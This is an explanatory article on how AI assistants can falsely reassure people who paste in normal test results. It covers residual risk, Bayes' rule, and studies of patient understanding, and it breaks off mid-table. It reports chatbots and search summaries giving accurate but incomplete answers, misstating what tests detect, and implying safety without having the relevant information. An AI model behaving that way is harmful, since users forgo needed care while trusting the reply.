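# False reassurance when AI assistants explain normal test results

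## What is false reassurance, and how does it differ from other errors an AI can make with test results?

False reassurance happens when a test result, or an explanation of it, leads someone to believe their risk of disease is lower than it is. Doctors knew about the problem long before chatbots existed, but it has taken a new form now that people paste their blood tests and scan reports into AI assistants. These assistants include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, health-specific versions of them, and the AI summaries that appear above search results.

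An invented but ordinary case shows how false reassurance happens. A man of 61 has felt tired for two months and has lost four kilos without trying. His doctor orders a routine blood panel that includes a blood cell count and liver, kidney and thyroid tests. When the results appear in his phone app, he copies them into an assistant and asks whether anything is wrong. The assistant explains what each value measures and correctly says that all of them are in range. He is relieved, puts the weight loss down to stress and cancels his next appointment. But a panel like his cannot rule out most cancers, and his doctor meant it as a first step in finding the cause. Although the assistant's reply contained no errors, it made him less likely to find out why he is losing weight.

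### How results reach people before a clinician does

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act requires immediate online access to test results and clinical notes. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI* explains that patients can therefore read a result before they have spoken to a doctor. The urgent-care journal JUCM describes patients using AI while they wait for a clinician to interpret results, which may appear the same day.

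KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, provides the most direct figures on how many people do this. It polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 19% had used AI in the previous year to get explanations of medical tests, lab results or diagnoses. Among the 32% who had used AI for health at all, 41% (13% of all adults) had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes, and 28% (about 9% of all adults) said that getting results before they could discuss them with a provider was a major reason for turning to AI.

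The 19% includes people who asked about diagnoses or abnormal results, so the share who asked about a normal result must be smaller. But 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine, and many of them may have read an AI summary without thinking of it as using AI.

A second KFF poll, in May 2026, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026). In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which invites users to upload their medical records (American Academy of Family Physicians, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*). About 78% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were open to AI translating health information for patients (reported in Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*).

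Much of this use helps people. Scientific American describes a 77-year-old woman who asked the chatbot Claude to explain an imaging result and took its analysis to her follow-up appointment, where she felt better prepared to talk to her doctor. She used the chatbot much as the man in the example did, but unlike him, she kept her appointment.

### What a normal result means

A normal result is either a number inside the laboratory's reference interval or a negative result, which means the test did not detect what it was meant to detect. According to MedlinePlus' *How to Understand Your Lab Results*, a US government guide for patients, someone with a negative result is unlikely to have the condition but may need more tests. The guide also cautions that a number in range does not always guarantee good health, and that someone with symptoms may still need further testing.

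To set a reference interval, a laboratory measures a substance in a group of healthy people and keeps the middle 95% of the values. Timbrell's *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (2024) gives the recommended minimum as 120 people. Of these, 114 fall inside the interval, three above it and three below. One healthy person in twenty falls outside the interval on any given test, and a healthy person who takes ten independent tests has about a 60% chance of being in range on all ten.

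The interval is based only on healthy people, so by itself it doesn't show how many people with the disease would fall inside it too. The older term, "normal range", hid this. Timbrell points out that "normal" can mean healthy, common or harmless, or can refer to the bell-shaped normal distribution in statistics. Timbrell is mainly concerned with the distress of people who are told they are outside the range, but the word can also mislead people inside it, who may conclude that they are healthy when the laboratory hasn't tested that.

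A false negative is a normal result in a person who has the disease the test was meant to find. How often this happens depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease whom it flags. If 100 people with a disease take a test with a sensitivity of 80%, the test flags 80 of them and the other 20 get a normal result. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly leaves unflagged. The chance that a particular person with a normal result has the disease is called the residual risk. It depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity, and on how likely the disease was before the test.

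False reassurance means believing that your risk is lower than the risk that remains after a normal result, so it is different from a false negative. Suppose a woman has a false negative but knows that the test misses one case in five, and she goes back to her doctor when the symptom persists. She has not been falsely reassured. A man who believes his remaining risk is zero when it is 3% has been falsely reassured, even if he later turns out to be well.

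This makes false reassurance hard to count. The Eve Appeal, a British gynaecological cancer charity, commissioned a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 women in March 2026. Of those who had asked an AI platform about a gynaecological problem, 24% felt reassured that they did not need to worry and 28% felt encouraged to see a doctor, according to the charity's *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms* (2026). These women had asked about symptoms rather than test results, there were probably fewer than 200 of them, and many of those reassured may have had nothing to worry about. Counting reassured people is of little use for measuring false reassurance without also knowing their risk.

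### Four routes to false reassurance

The simplest way an assistant can give false reassurance is by misreading the result. It may use the wrong number or unit, or compare the number with a normal range that doesn't apply to that person's test. Laboratories use different methods, so MedlinePlus advises people to use only the range on their own report. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search page, gave people other ranges to use. The Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk* reports on a Guardian investigation into searches for the normal range of liver blood tests. The summaries listed numbers with little context and didn't account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts said these numbers could differ drastically from the ones that applied to the patient.

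The British Liver Trust, a charity that had identified the problem in early 2025, warned that people with serious liver disease might think their result was normal and skip a follow-up appointment (British Liver Trust, 2026). Google has since changed its summaries for these searches, but the charity says a differently worded question may still bring up a misleading one.

A milder form of misreading is to misjudge how important a finding is. KFF Health News reports that Colorado researchers had ChatGPT summarise 30 radiology reports and asked four patients about the summaries. In 108 of 118 valid responses, the patients said the summary clarified something in the original report. But ChatGPT sometimes overemphasised or underemphasised findings. A summary that underemphasises a finding can falsely reassure a patient even if every sentence is strictly true, but a clinician can still catch the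 error by comparing the summary with the report.

That check fails when the test itself missed the disease. The laboratory's measurement and the assistant's report that nothing was found can both be correct while the person is ill. *False-negative results in screening programs* (Petticrew, Sowden and Lister-Sharp, 2001) concluded that false negatives occur even in high-quality programmes. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust complained that AI Overviews did not warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal liver test results, an omission that accurate reference ranges would not have fixed.

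Doctors can miss a disease because the reference interval doesn't suit the patient. Timbrell notes that people of Black ethnic origin tend to have higher vitamin B12 levels than others, while laboratories derive their intervals mainly from white populations. Doctors have probably missed some cases of deficiency as a result. If an assistant tells such a patient "your B12 is within the range on your report", the statement is correct, but the patient may still be deficient.

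False reassurance can also come from a test that could never have detected the disease in question. British charities have found AI systems misstating what a test can detect. *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries*, from the UK's Patient Information Forum, describes a summary that listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, although it checks for cell changes in the cervix. When The Eve Appeal put 25 scenarios to ChatGPT, one reply wrongly stated that cervical screening identifies abnormal cell changes in the vagina.

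The assistant need not make the mistake itself, however. Suppose a woman with vaginal bleeding asks what her normal cervical screening result means, and the assistant answers that the screening found no abnormal cells in her cervix. That is true, but it has almost no bearing on whether she has vaginal cancer. Repeating a test may find a disease that a false negative missed, but repeating her cervical screening would not replace an examination of the vagina.

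Finally, the assistant may read the result correctly while the person takes it to prove more than it does. This can happen even when the test is good and the result is a true negative. MedlinePlus gives the example of a strep A test, which shows whether particular bacteria are causing a sore throat. A negative result is good evidence against strep, but something else may still be wrong with a throat that has hurt for three months. People can also rely on a result for too long. The review *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* found that a benign breast diagnosis gave some women a sense of security for many years, although some benign breast conditions are a marker of higher risk.

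Of the four routes, only a misreading puts a mistake into the explanation. On the other three, every sentence can be true, and the man with the weight loss could be on any of them. He might have a liver disease that his liver tests missed, or a cancer that the panel doesn't cover. Or the panel might have correctly ruled out thyroid trouble, and he took that to mean he was well. The assistant's reply would be the same in all three cases, and a reviewer who checked it line by line against the laboratory report would find no error.

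Monica Agrawal, a computer scientist at Duke University, studies such answers. Spivey reports in *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* that Agrawal distinguishes them from hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts. These answers are technically correct but medically inappropriate because they lack context. Agrawal's team collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that patients' questions looked nothing like the exam-style questions developers mostly use to test their models. Exam questions usually include the relevant history, whereas the man who pasted in his blood panel didn't mention his weight.

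### Whether to treat it as a distinct harm

One argument for treating false reassurance as a separate category is that it arises from omission. Someone can point to the false sentence in a hallucination and have it corrected, whereas a falsely reassuring explanation leaves something out, such as a question about symptoms or a statement of what the test cannot detect.

Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, studied a close parallel outside medicine by replaying cases based on real US National Weather Service alerts through a Claude-based assistant. Without access to the alerts, the assistant gave the impression of calm conditions while a warning was in force in 26 of 69 cases. It always did so implicitly, never by denying that there was an alert. Instructing it to disclose that it could not see alerts did not help (31 of 69, a difference that chance could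 explain). Giving it the alerts eliminated the false reassurance. The parallel is imperfect because a developer can supply an existing weather alert, whereas nobody yet knows why the man is losing weight.

An omission can also be partial, as when a reply includes a caution but gives it little space. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of how models handle patients' questions that rest on false assumptions, physicians reviewed ten replies in which GPT-5 addressed the assumption. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less. The physicians also noted that models tend to answer within the patient's framing without first asking about the wider symptoms. The sample is very small and the study was not about test results, but it suggests that including a caution is weak evidence that a reader will take it in.

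Another argument is that false reassurance gives patients no reason to seek help, while a false alarm can send them to a doctor. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that he may spend the first ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment "talking the patient down" from what a chatbot said. This takes up much of the appointment, but he can correct the error, whereas a falsely reassured patient stays at home. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) observes that patients may not realise a reply is dangerous until they have acted on it and been harmed. It cites an elderly man whom ChatGPT reassured during a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke.

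The harm appears later and somewhere else. According to *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’*, delays after an all-clear can be long and can extend to new symptoms. By then a hospital is dealing with the consequences, and the company behind the assistant may have recorded a satisfied user. In KFF's poll, 92% of those who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the replies. Someone who has just heard that everything is in range has good reason to be satisfied too, so user ratings are a poor way to detect this harm.

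One argument against treating false reassurance as a separate category of AI error is that it predates AI assistants. Petticrew and colleagues reviewed the harms of false negatives in 2001 and found them underinvestigated. In the interview study *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, some patients disregarded persisting or worsening symptoms because they trusted the test or "the word of the doctor". On this view, the harm comes from medical testing, and an AI assistant is just another way to deliver the results.

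Existing labels such as "misdiagnosis" may cover only some cases of false reassurance. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry, *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), on a 37-year-old man in Ireland with a sore throat. ChatGPT told him that cancer was unlikely, he put off seeing a doctor, and months later he learned that he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. The monitor's AI-generated text classifies this as misleading advice that caused indirect harm. No test result was involved, but someone who regards false reassurance as ordinary misdiagnosis would put this case in the same category as that of the man with the blood panel. However, cancer is unlikely in most 37-year-olds with a sore throat, so ChatGPT's statement could have been reasonable as a probability and still have been bad grounds for waiting months. "Misdiagnosis" does not cover such a statement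 if the term means a wrong statement about what the patient has.

Whether false reassurance is a form of overtrust depends on what the person trusts too much. If people simply believe machines too readily, false reassurance is one result among many and needs no remedy of its own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to doctors, and 69% of KFF's physical-health users trusted AI tools to provide reliable health information. But the man with the blood panel was right to trust the assistant to read his results. He was mistaken about what a blood panel can show, and he could have made the same mistake with the printout alone.

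There is also some doubt about how easily a normal result misleads people. Focus group participants in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* thought that a negative test for hidden blood in the stool might delay a visit to the doctor for a while, but not if symptoms persisted. They mostly expected other people to delay. These predictions are weaker evidence than a record of what people did.

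Needless alarm is a separate error that could also do harm. Most normal results are good news, and an assistant that hedged every one of them would cause unnecessary worry and appointments. Assistants also don't always reassure. NDTV's *ChatGPT Diagnoses Woman With Cancer, Year Later, Doctors Confirm It* describes a young woman in Paris who had night sweats and itchy skin in early 2024, but whose test results showed no red flags. She asked ChatGPT, which suggested blood cancer. She dismissed the warning, and nearly a year later her doctors confirmed it.

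## How much risk remains after a normal result, and when is it enough to act on?

A normal result lowers the chance of disease, but it can leave one person with almost no risk and another with a substantial risk. Much of the difference comes from the pre-test probability, the chance of disease before the test, which doctors judge from a person's age, symptoms and history. A laboratory report contains little of this information, so someone who pastes only the report into an assistant leaves out much of what it needs to estimate the remaining risk.

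### Counting people

Suppose 10,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%, and each has a 1% pre-test probability of having the disease.

- Of the 10,000 people, 100 have the disease. The test flags 50 of them, and the other 50 get a normal result.
- The remaining 9,900 do not have the disease. The test wrongly flags 99 of them, and 9,801 get a normal result.
- That makes 9,851 normal results, 50 of which belong to people with the disease. The residual risk is 50 ÷ 9,851, or about 0.5%.

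Now suppose that 10,000 people with more worrying symptoms take the same test, and that their pre-test probability is 30%. A normal result goes to 1,500 of the 3,000 people who have the disease and 6,930 of the 7,000 who don't. The residual risk is 1,500 ÷ 8,430, or about 18%. Everyone with a normal result reads the same word, "negative", but those who started at 30% are about 35 times as likely to have the disease as those who started at 1%.

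*Sense and sensitivity* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2021) discusses a real test with almost the same accuracy, a rapid Covid test that Liverpool tried out on people without symptoms. Of 3,026 people who took both the rapid test and a more accurate laboratory test, 45 were infected according to the laboratory test. The rapid test missed 23 of them, a sensitivity of 48.9%, and its specificity was 99.9%. Even so, someone with a negative rapid test had only a 0.8% chance of being infected, because the chance was just 1.5% before the test. A person with a fever whose partner has Covid might have a 30% chance of being infected before the test. If the test worked no better in people with symptoms, a negative result would leave that person with an 18% chance.

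Test makers and researchers often report the negative predictive value, which is the share of people with a normal result who do not have the disease. This value can be high even for a poor test if few people have the disease. In Liverpool it was 99.2%, but 98.5% of the participants were uninfected, so a test that returned a negative result for everyone would have scored 98.5%.

### The same sum with odds

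Counting people is easy to follow, but it means starting again for every new pre-test probability. Odds are a shortcut. The odds of a disease are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 30% is 30 to 70.

Among people with normal results, only the cases that the test missed remain from the group with the disease, which is a share of 1 − sensitivity. From the group without the disease, the share that remains is the specificity. The odds therefore change by a fixed factor:

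odds after a normal result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

The factor on the right is the negative likelihood ratio. For the imaginary test it is 0.50 ÷ 0.99, or 0.505. If the probability before the test is 1%, a normal result lowers the odds from 0.0101 to 0.0051. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, which here is 0.5%. If the probability before the test is 30%, the odds fall from 0.429 to 0.216, and the probability after the test is 0.216 ÷ 1.216, or 18%.

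This is Bayes' rule applied to a normal result. Written out in full, with p for the pre-test probability, it is:

residual risk = p × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

A ratio of 0 would mean that a normal result rules out the disease, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it leaves the risk unchanged. When a disease is unlikely, multiplying its probability by the ratio gives approximately the risk that remains after a normal result, so this test roughly halves a small risk. It reduces a large risk by a much smaller proportion, for example from 90% to 82%.

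### How real tests compare

Some tests miss few enough cases to rule out a disease in some patients. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) looks for hidden blood in a stool sample. *Interpreting negative test results when assessing cancer risk in general practice* (Bradley, Nicholson and Funston, 2021) gives its sensitivity for bowel cancer as 91% in people who see their GP with symptoms. The paper puts the specificity of FIT and two other cancer tests between 90% and 94%. These figures give FIT a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.1.

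Chest X-rays miss some lung cancers. In *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms*, Bradley, Hatton and colleagues (2020) studied a service in Leeds that let people over 50 with possible symptoms of lung cancer request an X-ray without seeing a GP. Within a year of 8,996 X-rays, doctors had diagnosed 114 lung cancers. The X-ray had been positive in 86 of these cases and negative in 28, a sensitivity of 75%. Of the 8,043 negative X-rays, 28 were therefore followed by a lung cancer diagnosis within a year, a residual risk of 0.35%.

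To check for ovarian cancer, GPs measure CA125, a protein in the blood. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2026), an evidence review from the body that writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, relies on two large studies of British GP records. With a cut-off of 35 units, the test detected 86.5% of invasive ovarian cancers in women aged 50 and over, but only 72.5% to 75.3% in younger women.

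Applying these figures to the same two starting risks shows how much the tests differ. The smartwatch alert row uses Apple's own accuracy figures.

| Test and disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative likelihood ratio | Residual risk from 1% | Residual risk from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT, bowel cancer | 91% | 90–94% | 0.10 | 0.1% | 4% |
| CA125, ovarian cancer, age 50 and over | 86.5% | 94% | 0.14 | 0.1% | 6% |
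| CA125, ovarian cancer, under 50 | 75% | 92.5% | 0.27 | 0.3% | 10% |
| Chest X-ray, lung cancer | 75% | 90% | 0.27 | 0.3% | 10% |
| Rapid Covid test, no symptoms | 49% | 99.9% | 0.51 | 0.5% | 18% |
| Smartwatch alert, high blood pressure | 41% | 92% | 0.64 | 0.6% | 21% |

FIT is the best of these at ruling out disease, but a normal result would still leave a 4% risk of bowel cancer in someone whose risk was 30% before the test. The same limit applies to two well-known rule-out tests in emergency medicine. Doctors use D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolved clots, to exclude a clot in the leg or lung only when they already think one unlikely. High-sensitivity troponin tests, which detect a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, are very good at excluding a heart attack as long as enough time has passed since the pain began.

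A meta-analysis, *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, found that chest X-rays had a sensitivity of 81%, higher than in the Leeds service, but a much lower specificity, 68%. These differences almost cancel out, so the negative likelihood ratio is 0.28, compared with 0.27 for Leeds. The meta-analysis advises GPs not to be reassured by a clear X-ray if they strongly suspect cancer.

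Doctors get little feedback on these misses. According to Bradley and colleagues, a full-time GP sees about one new case of lung cancer a year, so a chest X-ray will miss the cancer in one of that GP's patients roughly every five years. But if a widely used assistant explained a million negative X-rays from people like those in Leeds, about 3,500 of its users would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year.

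Other common blood tests are even less reliable for ruling out disease. Inflammatory markers such as C-reactive protein rise with infection and some cancers, but many tumours cause no rise, so a normal value cannot exclude cancer. Liver enzymes, which leak into the blood from injured liver cells, are no better at ruling out serious liver disease, as the British Liver Trust pointed out in its complaint about search summaries.

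### When silence is the normal result

Some devices warn of a possible problem but never report a normal result. In September 2025 US regulators cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns people who may have high blood pressure. The watch's optical sensor records how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat, in one-minute samples taken about every two hours, but it does not measure blood pressure (Apple, 2025). Software gives each sample a risk score, averages the scores over 30 days and sends an alert only if the average passes a cut-off.

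Apple tested the feature on people with no diagnosis of high blood pressure, who also measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff twice a day for 30 days. Of the 1,863 people with enough data, 585 had high blood pressure, and the watch alerted 241 of them. It did not alert the other 344, or 1,179 of the 1,278 people whose blood pressure was not high. So 23% of the people who received no alert had high blood pressure. Apple had set the cut-off to keep false alerts rare, which meant missing more cases.

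Researchers in Utah and Pennsylvania then combined these accuracy figures with a national health survey to estimate what silence means for different Americans. University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* gives the results:

| Adults with no known high blood pressure | Chance of having it before | Chance after no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 34% |
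| Hispanic | 24% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 36% | 26% |

An estimated third of people over 60 who wear an Apple Watch and get no hypertension notification have high blood pressure. Across all adults, the figure is 21%, according to ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch hypertension notifications may give false reassurance*.

These estimates apply the same sensitivity and specificity to everyone. Apple found that the watch detects a larger share of cases in older users but also gives them more false alerts. Better detection lowers their residual risk and more false alerts raise it slightly, so the true figure for people over 60 may be a little below 34%. That would still be far too high to justify skipping a proper cuff measurement.

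Apple says the feature is not a screening test, and it tells people during set-up that not everyone with high blood pressure will get an alert. But that message appears only once, and users can then go months without an alert. A user who later asks an assistant "my watch has never warned me, so is my blood pressure fine?" has no document to paste in, so the assistant would already have to know that the watch misses 59% of cases.

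### What the formula leaves out

A test's sensitivity changes with the time since symptoms or exposure began, but the formula treats it as fixed. Troponin takes some hours to rise, so a blood sample from the first hour or two of chest pain can be normal during a heart attack, which is why hospitals repeat the test. The usual blood test for Lyme disease looks for antibodies, which the body takes several weeks to produce. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence against the disease a week after a tick bite, but good evidence two months later. To interpret such a result, an assistant needs to know when the symptoms or exposure began and when the person gave the sample.

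A normal result also becomes less informative over time. When Bradley and colleagues followed the Leeds patients for two years instead of one, the number of lung cancers rose to 154, and the X-ray had been positive in only 63% of them. Some of the extra cancers had probably started after the X-ray, so not all of the negative X-rays were errors. Either way, a clear X-ray from 18 months ago is weak evidence about a cough that began last month. Similarly, NICE's guideline for GPs, *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026), recommends a FIT for people with possible symptoms of bowel cancer even if an earlier one from the national screening programme was negative.

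Tests tend to find advanced disease more easily than early disease. The rapid Covid test detected 86% of infections in people with the most virus, compared with 49% overall. Apple's watch alerted 54% of people with the more severe stage of high blood pressure and 30% of those with the milder stage. Sensitivity also depends on what researchers count as a case. In one of the two CA125 studies, counting borderline tumours as well as invasive cancers lowered the sensitivity in women under 50 from 72.5% to 62.5%. A published sensitivity is an average over the cases in a study, so a normal result is better evidence against severe disease than against the early disease that patients most want to find.

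When someone has several normal results, the likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the tests miss different people. In that case, two normal results from the imaginary test would take a risk of 30% down to 10%. But if a bowel tumour isn't bleeding, a second FIT the next day may well miss it for the same reason as the first, and the risk will hardly fall. Even for well-known pairs of tests, researchers may not have measured the combined effect. NICE looked for studies of CA125 and ultrasound used together in women with symptoms, and found none that met its criteria.

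Reducing a number to "normal" or "abnormal" also loses information. Bradley and colleagues point out that a value just below the cut-off carries more risk than a very low one. The direction of change also matters. Suppose a man's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has been around 155 grams per litre for years and is now 134. Many laboratories would report both values as normal, so only his earlier results would show that he has lost about a seventh of his haemoglobin. One possible cause is slow bleeding from the bowel.

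Some tests don't bear on the disease the person is worried about. If 95% of people with a certain cancer are in the normal range, the same percentage as healthy people, the negative likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, and a normal result doesn't change the estimated risk of that cancer. The ratio is close to 1 for most items on a routine blood panel and most cancers. Adding more such items makes the report longer and more impressive without lowering the estimated risk.

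Finally, the formula deals with one disease at a time, but a symptom can have many causes. NICE has separate recommendations for symptoms such as weight loss because the risk of each cancer may be low while the total risk is much higher. If six cancers each had a 0.6% chance of explaining someone's weight loss, a test that excluded one of them would only reduce the total from 3.6% to 3%. Bradley and colleagues advise doctors to limit their reassurance when they ordered a test because of a general sense that something was wrong, even if the result makes one disease very unlikely.

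### When the remaining risk is worth acting on

No test brings the risk to zero, so at some point it makes sense to stop looking. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for deciding when. If the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a higher threshold, the doctor should treat without further tests. In between, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

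For someone who has just had a normal result, the residual risk becomes the new probability, and what matters is whether it lies above the testing threshold for the next test. Three quantities besides accuracy determine that threshold:

- B, the benefit of treating someone who has the disease
- H, the harm of treating or investigating someone who doesn't have it
- T, the harm of the next test itself, which everyone who takes it bears

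Let p be the residual risk, s the sensitivity of the next test and f the share of people without the disease whom it wrongly flags. The expected gain from testing is p × s × B, minus (1 − p) × f × H, minus T. Testing is worthwhile when this is above zero, which happens when:

p > (f × H + T) ÷ (f × H + s × B)

The threshold for further testing depends on the burden of the next test, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose the next test finds 95% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without the condition. Treating a real case adds 100 points, and pursuing a false alarm subtracts 5. If the test is a scan that subtracts 1 point per patient for radiation, time and worry, the threshold is 1.6%. It rises to 3.1% for a more invasive procedure that subtracts 2.5 points, and falls to 0.6% for a blood test that subtracts 0.1. A residual risk of 0.5% would fall just short of the threshold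 for even the blood test, while a residual risk of 18% would justify any of the three.

The best-known published threshold is the 3% that NICE uses for suspected cancer. According to NICE's *2024 exceptional surveillance of suspected cancer*, the original guideline recommended referral or investigation for symptoms that carried at least a 3% risk, with exceptions for children, young people and certain tests. If referral simply benefits each person with cancer and harms each person without it, accepting a 3% threshold means valuing the benefit at about 32 times the harm (97 ÷ 3).

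Among the Leeds patients with a negative X-ray, the risk of a lung cancer diagnosis within a year was below 1% for every single symptom except coughing up blood, so most of them did not need urgent referral. Coughing up blood still carried a risk of 2.9% at one year and 3.9% at two. NICE tells GPs to refer people aged 40 and over with unexplained coughing of blood, whatever the X-ray shows. An assistant that told such a person "your chest X-ray was clear" would be correct, but the person would still need a referral.

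Whether a CA125 result counts as normal now depends on the woman's age. Bradley and colleagues put the risk of ovarian cancer with a CA125 of 34, just under the national cut-off when they wrote, at 0.9% for a woman of 40 and 3.3% for a woman of 70. Both results would have been called "normal" until April 2026, when NICE introduced cut-offs that vary with age. The cut-off for women in their seventies is now 25, so the 70-year-old's result calls for an ultrasound scan. An assistant that still relied on the old cut-off would wrongly tell her that it was normal.

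Strong grounds for suspicion can justify referral even after a normal result on a good test. A normal FIT would lower the risk of cancer below the 3% referral threshold for anyone whose starting risk was below about 24%, which includes most people who see a GP about bowel symptoms. But NICE says that a result below the cut-off should not delay referral when a doctor remains seriously concerned about cancer because of unexplained symptoms, such as a lump in the abdomen.

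The 61-year-old man with the normal blood panel may have met the threshold for urgent investigation or referral before his blood test. Since April 2026 NICE has recommended this for people aged 60 and over who have lost more than 5% of their weight within six months without explanation. His four-kilo loss would qualify if he had weighed less than 80 kg beforehand. NICE chose these limits because the risk of cancer in this group was 3% or more, although the evidence came from a single study and NICE rated its certainty as low. Most tests in a routine panel have likelihood ratios close to 1 for the cancers in question, so his normal results would barely change that risk.

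A risk below 3% can justify a next step that costs much less than an urgent referral. For women over 50, NICE's new CA125 cut-offs for an ultrasound scan correspond to a risk of about 1.4%. NICE chose them partly on cost. In an economic model that the committee considered, offering scans from a risk of 1% cost £25,712 for each additional year of healthy life, above the £20,000 that NICE normally regards as good value. The cut-offs it adopted cost £12,593. For women aged 40 to 49, a CA125 of 35 or more corresponds to a risk below 3%, but the committee kept that cut-off because a higher one would have missed cancers. By the same logic, the threshold for an inexpensive step such as a phone call to the GP should be lower still.

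Lowering the threshold has drawbacks, however. Bradley and colleagues calculate that finding one more cancer among GP patients with negative results would mean investigating about 330 people after a chest X-ray, 500 after a CA125 test and 1,000 after a FIT. Nearly all of them would have scans or procedures that found no cancer, and other patients would wait longer.

The benefit of an earlier diagnosis is uncertain too. *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* compared 376 lung cancer patients whose first X-ray had been negative with 1,753 whose first X-ray had been positive. The median wait for a diagnosis was 204 days after a negative X-ray and 43 days after a positive one. Yet doctors found the cancer at an early stage in 33.5% of patients with a negative X-ray, compared with 29.8% of those with a positive one. This doesn't prove that the delay was harmless, because X-rays probably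 miss small tumours more often, so the missed cancers may have been less advanced at first and progressed during the delay.

When NICE published the guideline in 2015, Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* complained that the panel had given no convincing argument for applying its 3% threshold to simple combinations of symptoms when more sophisticated ways of assessing risk were available. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the threshold model itself leads to too little testing when it treats a test that produces a range of values as simply positive or negative.

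A national threshold also has to serve patients who, as Bradley and colleagues note, vary in how much risk they will accept and often differ from their GP on this. One woman with a 1% chance of cancer may want a scan this week, while another may prefer to wait a month and see whether the symptom goes away. Both choices can be reasonable, but only if each woman knows that her risk is 1% and not zero.

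## Do people take a normal result as proof that they are healthy?

Most people who receive a normal result understand that some risk remains, but some take it to mean there is no risk. In surveys and experiments, their share has ranged from about one in twenty to almost half, and much of the difference comes from the words that accompany the result.

### What women understood from a normal smear

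The most realistic evidence comes from women who had just received their own results. French, Maissi and Marteau (2004), in *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results*, surveyed 226 women in Sheffield whose cervical smear had been normal. Each woman chose which of eight statements best described what the result meant for her. 68% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to have cervical cancer, both of which the researchers counted as correct. Another 23% thought they definitely did not have cervical cancer.

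The result letter sent to these women warned that the smear test "is not infallible" and asked them to contact their GP if they had unusual bleeding before the next one. Almost a quarter of the women were still certain they were free of the disease. Every woman with a normal result got the same letter, so the study can't show how much the warning helped. About a third of the women the researchers wrote to did not reply, and they may have understood their results less well than those who did.

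Only 5% of the women said they didn't know what their result meant, while 23% were wrongly certain, so self-rated understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding. HealthDay's *More than 2 in 3 patients view test results before their doctor* (2026) describes an analysis of a US survey with 4,982 participants. More than two-thirds of patients had read their results online before hearing from a clinician, and only 6.6% of these early readers reported a poor understanding of them, according to Medical Economics. A woman who wrongly believes that a normal smear rules out cancer would probably tell such a survey that she understood her result well.

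Marteau, Senior and Sasieni (2001) tested different explanations of a normal smear result in an experiment with 1,027 women. Of the women told only that the smear was normal, 52% understood that some risk of cervical cancer remained. Adding that the risk was low raised this to 70%, and adding numbers did not help further.

That sentence described the woman's risk, while the warning in the Sheffield letter described the test. A woman can accept that smear tests are sometimes wrong and still assume that hers was right. Whether the sentence stresses the good news or the bad also seems to matter. In other research on cervical screening, the odds of understanding that some risk remained were more than five times as high among women who read that they still had a risk as among women who read that their risk was lower than average.

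Some of the misunderstanding may come from the word "normal". When researchers asked women what normal and abnormal smear results meant, many defined a normal result as one that was not abnormal. Many of these women thought a normal result meant they had no cancer at present, but few thought it ruled out cancer in the future. The greater danger may therefore be that women dismiss a symptom they have now, rather than that they give up screening for good.

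### Adding one sentence to a Covid result

In March 2021, British researchers studied the same problem with lateral flow tests, the rapid Covid tests that millions of people were taking. They asked 1,200 UK adults to imagine that they had taken one as part of a local programme for people without symptoms, and that the result was negative. Each person read one of four versions of the result, either with or without a reminder to keep following the Covid rules. Participants then chose one of four statements about what the result meant. The correct one was "I am most likely not infectious with coronavirus".

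| What the message said | Share who chose the correct statement |
|---|---|
| "Your coronavirus test result is negative" | 54% |
| The above, plus the official wording: "It's likely you were not infectious when the test was done" | 71% |
| All of the above, plus "But there is still a chance you may be infectious" | 89% |
| All of the above, plus an infographic | 91% |

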